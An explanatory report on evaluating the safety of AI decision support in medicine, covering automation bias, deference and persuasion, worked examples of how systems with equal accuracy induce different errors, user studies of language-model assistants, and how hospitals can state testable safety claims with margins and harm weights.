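# Evaluating the safety of AI decision support: deference, persuasion and changes in error

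## What decision support is and how people come to rely on it

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation, a score or a warning to a person, who then makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may be getting worse, to mark suspicious areas on medical images and to suggest diagnoses. Pilots have worked with similar aids for decades. The software's output helps or harms only through what somebody does next, so evaluators have to find out how people behave when the advice is right and when it is wrong, as well as how often it is right.

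A nurse working at night on a hospital ward might have a screen that shows a deterioration score beside each patient's name. Software computes the score from pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results. If one patient's score jumps while he is sitting up, talking and looking well, she has to decide whether to call the doctor or wait.

An evaluator could test the software alone on the patients' records (AI-alone performance), the nurse working from the chart and the bedside without the score (unaided performance), and the nurse working with the score (assisted performance). Only assisted performance describes what happens to patients once the hospital switches the system on. Nobody can calculate it from the other two, because it depends on which of the nurse's decisions the score changes.

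A benchmark score measures only how well an AI performs without a user. The tester runs the model on a fixed set of cases and counts how many of its answers match the reference answers, such as an expert panel's diagnosis or the record of whether the patient went to intensive care. Sánchez (2026) excluded such studies from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, on the ground that they carry no information about how clinicians and software interact. An AI can score much higher alone than clinicians do when using it. In the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, the language model GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 92% alone, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

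The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which clinical software the agency regulates as a medical device, similarly describes decision support as software that informs or influences a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. To avoid regulation as a device, the software must also let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The nurse's score would probably count as a device on that reading. But the condition concerns what the maker intends and discloses, so an evaluator can learn whether nurses actually review that basis at night only by observing them.

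### The basic terms

A false positive is a warning or finding when the condition is absent, and a false negative is the lack of one when the condition is present. Both the software and the nurse can make either error, so evaluators have to state whose errors they are counting.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It can cause a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice. For example, a nurse follows a system's advice to call the emergency team, even though the patient's pulse, breathing and colour are all normal and a glance at the chart would show that somebody entered another patient's blood pressure. Automation bias can also cause an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a patient's breathing worsens over two hours, no alarm sounds, and a nurse who would have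 noticed on a ward without alarms does not.

These errors are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If the nurse wrongly relies on a low score, the mistake could be counted as following a false reassurance or as missing a problem because no warning appeared. Evaluators should probably decide how to classify such cases before they start counting.

Deference means adopting the AI's answer where it differs from the answer the person gave or would have given. A nurse who had decided to wait but called the doctor after seeing the high score has deferred, while one who was going to call anyway has only agreed. A count of how often nurses act in line with the score would include both. A switch to the AI's answer is helpful if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and harmful if it does the reverse.

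Persuasion is a change in belief or deference caused by how the system presents or argues for its advice, with the recommendation held fixed. For example, one group of nurses might see "call the doctor" while another sees the same words followed by a fluent paragraph about early sepsis. If more of the second group call, the difference is persuasion. This can happen whether or not the paragraph is correct.

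An error profile records which errors occur, in which cases, to whom, and how severe they are. Two wards might each miss five of a hundred deteriorating patients but have different error profiles. On one ward, the five have nothing in common. On the other, all five take beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse down, so a score based on pulse rate stays low as they get sicker. An error shift is a change in the profile when people start using the AI or when its maker alters it, whether or not total accuracy changes.

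There is good reason to expect decision support to change which errors occur, because people and software tend to fail on different cases. Sánchez contrasts the characteristic errors of clinicians, such as anchoring on a first impression or settling on an answer too early, with those of algorithms, such as learning a spurious shortcut from the training data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as "jagged" because, as of February 2026, leading systems did well on some hard tasks and failed on others that look easier. A user who judges a system by its performance on hard cases may therefore be less careful with easier-looking cases that it gets wrong.

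### From cockpits to language models

The study of automation bias began in aviation. Investigators attributed many accidents to human error, and the industry and its regulators responded by automating more of the flight deck. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, suggested that the new aids might create new kinds of human error more than they removed existing ones. Her collaborators at NASA were already finding signs of this. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) listed evidence of commission and omission errors from pilots' own reports, flight simulators and students doing tasks unrelated to flying. It defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through.

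In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty students responded to 100 events in a simulated flight task, and half of the students had a computer aid that prompted them. The aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they got 83 right, against 72 for the unaided students. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, the aided students got between five and six right and the unaided students nearly all twelve. The aid was a simple scripted program and the students were not pilots, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in a hospital. But in any setting, an aid could improve decisions when it works and worsen them when it fails, and a single accuracy figure would hide this.

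The same problem arose in medicine with computer-aided image reading, where software marks a spot on a mammogram or a colonoscopy video and a specialist decides what it is. Sánchez reports randomized trials in which this software increased detection, and smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong.

Language models, which generate text in reply to text, changed the form of the advice. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, whereas a language model produces a diagnosis with reasons for it, and the user can ask it further questions. Sánchez points out that laboratory analysers supply data for the clinician to interpret, while these systems supply interpretations, which enter the clinician's deliberation directly. Persuasion was a minor concern with a warning light but is a larger one with a system that can produce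 arguments.

The meaning of "automation bias" has broadened. Mosier and Skitka used the term for a particular mental shortcut. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The EU's AI Act uses similar wording. Its article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) refers to "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

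This broader definition is easier to use because it does not require anyone to know what the user was thinking. But "over-relying" needs a standard for how much reliance would have been right. Skitka's students had been told that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so following the aid against the gauges was plainly a mistake. The nurse has no perfect gauge to check the score against. If the score is right more often than her own impression in cases like this one, and she has no time to check further, then going with the score is a sensible policy, and one bad outcome after following it is not yet evidence of bias.

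### Why people rely too much

Researchers have proposed several compatible causes. The most familiar is that people take mental shortcuts. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article that summarises the research for patient-safety staff, describes a general tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, which often means letting the technology decide. The article says this tendency is likely to matter more as tasks get more complex, as people handle several at once and as time runs short, all of which is normal on a ward.

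Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention a central role in both automation bias and complacency (roughly, monitoring a machine less closely than it needs). They treat the two as overlapping results of the same interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. That would explain why a careful person can use a system well on a quiet day and badly on a busy one.

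However, "shortcut" could mean either that the nurse never looks at the breathing rate or that she sees it contradicts the score and discounts it. Skitka designed a series of scenario studies to separate these possibilities by making the automated and the other information equally visible. The distinction matters in practice because moving the breathing rate next to the score could help a nurse who does not look at it, but would do little for one who looks and decides that the score is more likely to be right.

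Another proposed cause is the belief that machines are superior. According to PSQH, people often credit technology with more analytic ability than humans have, and so overestimate its performance. This surely happens, but it can't explain every case of over-reliance. Skitka's students *underestimated* their aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed its wrong instructions in about four cases out of six. An evaluator therefore can't learn how often users will follow a system's errors just by asking how much they trust it.

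Shared responsibility may be another reason people rely on decision support. People who share a job may each do less of it, and the same could happen when they share it with a computer. Skitka's group assumed that operators hand part of the responsibility for a decision to the automation, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. In a simulator study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters imposed accountability on pilots, performance did not change significantly. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Adding a second person does not obviously solve the problem, since researchers have documented the same errors in two-person crews.

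When the pilots in the cockpit study described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. This makes interviews after the fact a poor way to find out whether people checked.

All of these explanations place the cause in the user, which suggests that the remedy is to warn the user. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object to this approach. Under the Act, providers are supposed to make awareness of the bias possible, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. They seem right, at least about the ward. If the hospital gives one nurse twenty patients and a screen that shows the score in large red type but the breathing rate two clicks away, a training slide about automation bias probably won't change much.

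### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject advice they should have taken, so deferring less does not necessarily make them safer. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than one's own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), used an older, broader term, disuse, for the neglect or underuse of automation, and distinguished it from misuse, which is over-reliance. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers had set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

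Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 patients on the ward deteriorate in a given night, and the score flags 90% of them, which is 18. Suppose it also flags 10% of the 980 who are fine, which is 98. The nurses then get 116 alarms, and about five in six are false, even though the score is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. A nurse who learns from this to ignore the alarm will make no commission errors, because she never acts on a false alarm, but any of the 18 patients she would not have spotted herself will go without help.

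There is some evidence that this side of the problem is large. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a preprint review by an author at an AI company, reports that on judgement and decision tasks people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. Where everyone sees the same advice, simple accounting shows what that must involve:

*assisted accuracy − AI-alone accuracy = share of cases where people correct wrong advice − share where they override right advice*

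If the left side of the equation is negative, the right answers people discard outnumber the wrong ones they correct. The equation does not apply directly to a chatbot, because a user who asks a poor question may not get the answer the model gave in its benchmark test. It still gives a reason not to count every override as successful human oversight.

An evaluator therefore wants to know how well people tell right advice from wrong. This report calls that ability discrimination, and it is distinct from how much advice people follow overall. A nurse who follows every alarm and a nurse who ignores every alarm both show no discrimination. Training, warnings or a redesigned screen could move nurses from following every alarm to ignoring every alarm, and a study that counted only harmful switches would record that as a success.

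## Why equal accuracy does not mean equal safety

A hospital choosing between two deterioration scores will usually have an accuracy figure for each, but equal figures don't mean that the scores are equally safe. Accuracy measures how often the advice is right, while patients' safety depends on the decisions people make after seeing it.

### What a benchmark leaves open

In any case where a person decides with an AI's advice, the advice is either wrong or right, and the final decision can be wrong either way. The probability of a wrong final decision is therefore the sum of two terms:

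*P(final wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(final wrong given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(final wrong given AI right)*

"P(final wrong given AI wrong)" means the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which people's final decision is also wrong. The formula is arithmetic, so it holds however users behave, as long as each piece of advice counts as either right or wrong.

A benchmark measures P(AI wrong), which also determines P(AI right). It therefore gives the first factor of each term but not the second. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time. Users who catch all of its mistakes and accept all of its right answers make no errors. Users who accept everything are wrong 10% of the time. Users who accept all of its mistakes and reject some of its right answers are wrong more often. The benchmark score is the same in all three cases.

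The missing factors depend on the users, the screen and the time available. They also depend on which cases the AI gets wrong, because a nurse is more likely to catch a mistake about a patient she would have judged correctly without the AI.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It distinguishes losses caused by following recommendations too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell which ones to follow. It measures both against the payoff that a rational decision-maker would expect on the same task. Two groups of users could therefore do equally badly for different reasons, and would probably need different remedies.

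### Three systems with the same score

AI systems with the same accuracy can affect people's decisions differently. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, people working alone get 850 right and 150 wrong, and three AI systems, A, B and C, are each right on 900. We assume that people who are already right stay right when the advice is right, and that the final decision is wrong if the person and the AI would both be wrong. The total number of right decisions can then change only through helpful switches, which each add one, and harmful switches, which each remove one.

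System A is wrong on 100 cases. People alone would get 50 of these right, which makes 50 possible harmful switches, and would get the other 50 wrong. Since people alone get 150 cases wrong altogether, the AI is right on the remaining 100, and these are the possible helpful switches. Users make 70% of the possible helpful switches (70 cases) and 40% of the possible harmful ones (20 cases), so the assisted total is 850 + 70 − 20 = 900 correct answers.

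System B is also wrong on 100 cases, but people alone would get 90 of them right, so there are 90 possible harmful switches. The other 10 are among the 150 cases that people alone would get wrong, which leaves 140 possible helpful switches. Like A's users, B's users make 70% of the helpful switches (98 cases) and 40% of the harmful ones (36 cases), so they get 850 + 98 − 36 = 912 cases right.

System C is wrong on the same mix of cases as B, but its users follow it more, perhaps because its explanations are more convincing or because they have less time to check. They make 90% of the possible helpful switches (126 cases) and 70% of the harmful ones (63 cases), which results in 850 + 126 − 63 = 913 correct decisions.

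| Per 1,000 cases | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone right | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Possible helpful switches | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Helpful switches made | 70 | 98 | 126 |
| Possible harmful switches | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful switches made (induced errors) | 20 | 36 | 63 |
| Final decision right | 900 | 912 | 913 |
| Final wrong given AI wrong | 70% | 46% | 73% |
| Final wrong given AI right | 3.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

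The benchmark did not measure the factors in the last two rows. For system C, these factors give 0.10 × 0.73 + 0.90 × 0.016, or about 0.087, which matches the 87 wrong decisions.

Comparing A with B shows the effect of where the AI's errors fall. B's errors overlap less with its users' own, so B can correct more of their mistakes but can also mislead them in more cases they would have got right alone. Although both groups respond to advice in the same way, B's users make 12 more right decisions than A's users and 16 more induced errors.

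The comparison between B and C is more worrying for an evaluator. Their assisted accuracy differs by only one case, which no trial of an affordable size could detect, yet induced errors nearly double, from 36 with B to 63 with C. In the 230 cases where only the AI or only the user is right, C's users follow the AI 189 times and B's users follow it 134 times. This extra deference corrects 28 more of the users' own mistakes but induces 27 more errors, so overall accuracy barely changes.

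B and C would look equivalent in a study that measured only assisted accuracy. But with C, 63 in every 1,000 patients would get a wrong decision when they would have got a right one without the system. Whether that makes C less safe depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which evaluators have to settle when they state the safety claim. If the extra induced errors were missed cases of sepsis and the extra repairs prevented only unnecessary phone calls to the doctor, few people would call the two systems equally safe.

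The switching rates here are invented, but 70% is not implausibly high for harmful switches, since Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong instructions about four times out of six.

### What happened when people used the models

The example establishes that benchmark scores *could* mislead. Several studies have checked whether they do.

The GPT-4 scores of 92%, 76% and 74% come from a trial that is now nearly three years old and mostly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians in November and December 2023, giving them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the reference sources. Graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the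 findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The percentages are therefore marks for reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

After statistical adjustment, the difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored an adjusted 16 points higher than physicians without it, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30. The AI-alone result comes from only three runs of a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

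Nobody knows why access to GPT-4 made so little difference. Sánchez notes that the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting and dismissal of correct suggestions, remain untested. Because the trial compared two separate groups, it can't show how often physicians replaced a right idea of their own with a wrong one from GPT-4. A difference of 2 points could come from a few switches, nearly all of them helpful, or from many helpful and harmful switches that mostly cancelled out.

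The same model helped physicians more on a different task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomized 92 physicians to work through five patient management cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such trials, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The review suggests that the task, the information available, the scoring or the interaction could explain the difference.

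A chatbot's advice depends on what the user types, so even P(AI wrong) may differ from its benchmark value. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to that choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

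When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

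The conversations went wrong at two points. First, users often left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestions. A relevant condition came up in at least 66% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers, so in roughly three conversations out of ten, the user left out a relevant condition that had come up. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the users finally listed, so users did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the suggestions.

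The models also made errors that a fixed set of exam questions would probably not reveal. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions that matched the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models, and several scores above 80% corresponded to human results below 20%. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did, and their performance on a given scenario had no relationship to people's performance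 on it.

All three models are now old, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for current chatbots. The participants were also imagining an illness rather than having one. The gap is still a good reason to doubt that a better exam score will lead to an equal improvement for users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users will benefit.

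Differences in accuracy between models can also shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Working alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question themselves first. Users' questions were less clear than the benchmark's, but users also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of these than GPT-4o.

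Chang and colleagues also checked whether AI-alone accuracy on a question predicted assisted accuracy on the same question, and found a correlation of about 0.45. If users had simply received the answers the model gave when tested alone, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised it to only 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether users had tried the question first. So even with both the AI-alone and the unaided results, an evaluator can predict assisted accuracy only roughly.

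### How general the pattern is

The widest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper converted each result to Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

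People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When people did better alone, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, come close to a direct test of the three-system argument. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. Together, people and AI reached 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds. The AI would have scored the same on a benchmark of either task, yet its users were wrong about three times as often on the reviews as on the birds. The AI alone misclassified 27% of the birds, but people using it misclassified only 10%, so they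 must have corrected its errors on at least 17% of the birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That seems plausible, though a weaker AI also leaves more for people to correct, which may explain part of the pattern. Either way, the hospital cannot assume that a system that helped specialists will help junior staff in the same way.

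Nearly all the variation among the results came from real differences between experiments rather than from chance, so an average is a poor guide to any particular system. In the preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if people did better with the AI than alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. Many of the experiments recorded only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where rare errors have severe consequences, it could make sense to keep a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the person prevents some of those errors.

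In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and questioned whether the experiments gave people a fair chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.17), but the difference was uncertain and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

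If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn when to trust an AI, and first-session results may be too pessimistic. That is more encouraging for a radiologist who gets biopsy results back than for the night nurse, who may never hear what happened to the patient she decided not to call about. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

### When a more accurate AI does reduce harm

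A developer could reply that all of this is an argument for better AI. A system that is right 99% of the time gives wrong advice less often than one that is right 90% of the time, so it has fewer chances to harm people by misleading them.

The three-system example supports this reply, because induced errors in it can never outnumber the AI's own errors. A new system that was wrong on only 30 cases in 1,000 would therefore induce fewer errors than B's 36 or C's 63, even if every user followed it blindly. The evidence on total accuracy also supports the reply. Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger gain over people working alone in the experiments where the AI was better than people (*g* = 0.74). Steyvers and Kumar note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that users can improve by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are.

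For smaller improvements, the reply depends partly on *which* errors disappear. Suppose system A's errors fall from 100 to 50, and the 50 removed are all ones that people alone would also have made. The remaining 50 are then all on cases that people alone would have got right, so there are still 50 possible harmful switches, and at the same 40% rate users still make 20 of them. Possible helpful switches rise from 100 to 150, users make 105 of them, and assisted accuracy goes from 900 to 935. That is a real benefit and probably a good reason to install the new version, but it does not reduce the number of induced errors.

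Safety also depends on whether users stay as careful as before. Suppose the makers of system B halve its errors evenly, so that 50 remain and people alone would get 45 of these right. At a harmful-switch rate of 40%, induced errors fall from 36 to 18. If users get so used to good advice that the rate doubles to 80%, induced errors return to 36.

In the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, recruiters with the higher-quality AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. The recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and spent longer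 on the résumés.

The experiment shows that the harm from people making less effort can outweigh the benefit of more accurate advice, so evaluators can't assume that reliance will stay constant when accuracy improves. But it is one experiment in one trade, and it doesn't show that hospitals should buy less accurate software.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reaches a related conclusion by modelling a person who either accepts each recommendation or solves the case independently. In its simulations on real datasets, the most accurate AI did not always give the best team result, and a slightly less accurate AI could be the better choice if its performance was predictable. For example, a system that fails only on patients taking beta blockers might be safer than a slightly more accurate one that fails unpredictably, if the nurses know about this weakness.

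Greater accuracy reliably reduces induced errors if three conditions hold: the new version corrects some mistakes that had led users away from right answers, it makes no mistakes on cases the old version got right, and users follow its remaining mistakes no more often than before. Induced errors also fall, regardless of how users behave, if the new version makes fewer mistakes in total than the number of errors the old version induced. Developers can look for new mistakes by running both versions on the same cases, but they have to watch people use the new version to find out whether users have become less careful.

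Even when an AI is more accurate than doctors, its remaining mistakes may be the ones that matter most. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a comparison on real emergency department cases in which OpenAI's o1 beat attending physicians at every stage of diagnosis that the researchers measured. But o1 was not significantly better than physicians at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that doctors must consider even when they are unlikely.

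## Stating the safety claim: users, comparator and harms

"The tool is safe" is too vague to test. A nurse could make fewer mistakes with an AI deterioration score than with no help, but more than with the paper chart her ward uses now. Before recruiting nurses or collecting cases, evaluators have to replace the phrase with a claim specific enough that a result could contradict it.

### What the claim has to name

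For the ward's score, the claim might be:

*When registered nurses on adult medical wards use version 3 of the score at night to decide whether to call a doctor, their decisions cause at most 5 more points of harm per 1,000 patient-nights than with the current observation chart.*

This claim specifies the decision, the users, the setting, the comparator and the largest worsening the hospital will accept. The evaluators also need a list of the harms to count. It should include missed deterioration, late calls and unnecessary calls. Unnecessary calls belong on the list because they take doctors' time away from sick patients. If only missed deterioration counted, a score that raised the alarm for every patient would pass.

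A vague safety claim is easy to defend after a bad result. If the claim doesn't say who the users are, a maker whose score misled trainees can reply that it built the score for experienced nurses. If the claim doesn't mention night shifts, someone can test the score on a quiet afternoon and apply the result to a nurse with twenty patients at night. The claim also needs the version number, because an update can change which patients the score gets wrong.

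### How much worse is acceptable

The limit of "at most 5 more points" is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that still counts as acceptable. Let *d* be the harm with the AI minus the harm with the comparator, and *M* the margin. A trial supports the claim only if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d* lies below *M*. With a margin of 5, an estimate of +1 with an interval from −2 to +4 passes. Although an estimate of 0 is better, it fails if its interval runs from −8 to +8, because the data are compatible with 8 extra points of harm.

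This test is stricter than requiring "no significant difference", a result that a small enough trial will nearly always produce. In the 2023 trial of GPT-4 in diagnosis, the interval ran from 4 points worse with the model to 8 points better. That result would meet a margin of 5 points but not one of 3. Evaluators should therefore fix the margin before they see the interval, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the verdict they want.

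The hospital should have a reason for setting a margin above zero. It might accept slightly more harm from these decisions if the score freed an hour of each nurse's shift for other care. If it is buying the score to reduce harm, it should require the trial to show a reduction. It also helps to convert the margin into a yearly total, since a small rate can add up. At a hospital with 100,000 patient-nights a year, a margin of five points per 1,000 patient-nights would allow up to 500 extra points of harm annually.

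In the three-system example, systems B and C have almost equal total errors, but C induces nearly twice as many errors as B. A single margin on total errors can't distinguish between them, so a hospital that cares about the difference needs a separate limit on induced errors.

### Compared with what

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write in *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark and trial of medical advice from AI, that concern about harm from such systems raises the question "compared with what?" An evaluator could sensibly choose at least four comparators, and a system can do well against one and badly against another.

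Comparing assisted work with **unaided work** shows how the AI changes people's decisions. This comparator also defines induced errors. But hardly anyone works entirely unaided, so a good result alone doesn't show that buying the AI would benefit patients.

To decide whether to switch the system on, the hospital needs to compare it with usual practice: the observation chart, advice from a colleague, or the older software. Usual practice has become harder to define because it now often includes AI. Wu and colleagues, citing a survey by the American Medical Association, state that 66% of American physicians use language models. If half the control group consults a chatbot, a trial may show little benefit from the new system only because both groups had AI. The evaluator should therefore record what the control group used.

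The **previous version** is the comparator for deciding whether to install an update. When the comparison allows a margin, small losses can add up over successive updates. Suppose each new release is 4 points worse than the last and the margin is 5. With large enough trials, every release will pass, and after five releases the ward will be 20 points worse off than when it started. To prevent this, the hospital can compare the current version with the original, or with the practice the original replaced, every few releases.

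The fourth comparator, an **error-free AI**, is possible only in tests where the evaluators know the right answers and can make all the advice correct. It shows how much harm would remain even if the model never made a mistake, which helps a hospital decide whether to pay for a better model. In the three-system example, A's users made 70% of the possible helpful switches. At that rate, if all the advice were right, they would correct 105 of their 150 initial errors, leaving 45 errors instead of A's 100. A perfect model would therefore remove 55 errors, and the hospital could remove the other 45 only by getting users to accept more correct advice.

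### How much worse is an induced error?

Suppose each ordinary error counts as 1 point of harm and each induced error counts as *w* points. In the three-system example, people working alone made 150 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases and no induced ones, for a total of 150 points. A's users made 80 ordinary errors and 20 induced ones, B's made 52 and 36, and C's made 24 and 63.

| Points of harm per 1,000 cases | A | B | C | Unaided |
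|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 100 | 88 | 87 | 150 |
| *w* = 2 | 120 | 124 | 150 | 150 |
| *w* = 3 | 140 | 160 | 213 | 150 |
| Worse than unaided work once *w* exceeds | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | |

The last row comes from setting each total equal to 150. For A, 80 + 20*w* = 150 gives *w* = 3.5. In this example, only helpful switches remove ordinary errors, so the break-even weight is the number of helpful switches divided by the number of harmful ones (70/20, 98/36 and 126/63). An evaluator who has counted both can report that ratio without deciding what *w* should be.

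C has the fewest errors but is best only when *w* is below about 1.04. B is best from there to 1.75, and A, the least accurate of the three, is best above 1.75.

One argument for setting *w* above 1 is that a patient harmed by an induced error would have received the right care if the hospital had not bought the system. Many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. A more practical argument is that induced errors may be harder to catch, since the colleague who checks the nurse's decision will probably see the same misleading score.

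On the other hand, a patient whose sepsis goes untreated is just as ill whether the nurse missed it on her own or because she relied on a reassuring score. At *w* = 3, a hospital would reject system B even though it prevents 62 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than it causes. The patients it would have helped matter as much as those it would have harmed. Patients don't know in advance which group they will be in, so they seem to have good reason to prefer fewer wrong decisions overall.

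That last argument works only if everyone faces roughly the same risks. If the induced errors fall mostly on patients taking beta blockers and the repairs mostly help everybody else, the first group can reasonably object to being harmed for the second group's benefit. So a high *w* looks hard to defend when risks are evenly spread, but much easier to defend when they aren't. In either case, severity needs its own weights. If a hospital raises *w* because its induced errors are missed emergencies, and also gives missed emergencies extra weight, it counts their severity twice.

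The developer shouldn't set *w*, because a low value favours its product. Researchers who have already seen the results shouldn't set it either. A hospital committee that includes patients is a better choice, provided it records the value before the trial starts. People who disagree with the committee's value can still compare the break-even weight with their own.

### Harm-graded tests of the AI alone

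Some newer benchmarks grade the harm in an AI's answers as well as their correctness. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly needed. An AI makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a needed one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

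In the current version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The main analysis covers the four tools and 20 of the models, mostly tested in May and June 2026. These systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Each case also had ten variants with changed details that should not have altered the advice, and every model did worse on those.

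More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which makes it hard to infer harm to patients from the results. An omission by the AI becomes the doctor's error only if the doctor also fails to think of the missing test or treatment. Wu and colleagues also say that their automatic grader was strict, often scoring an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. They describe the rates as indicators for the chosen cases rather than estimates of what happens in clinics.

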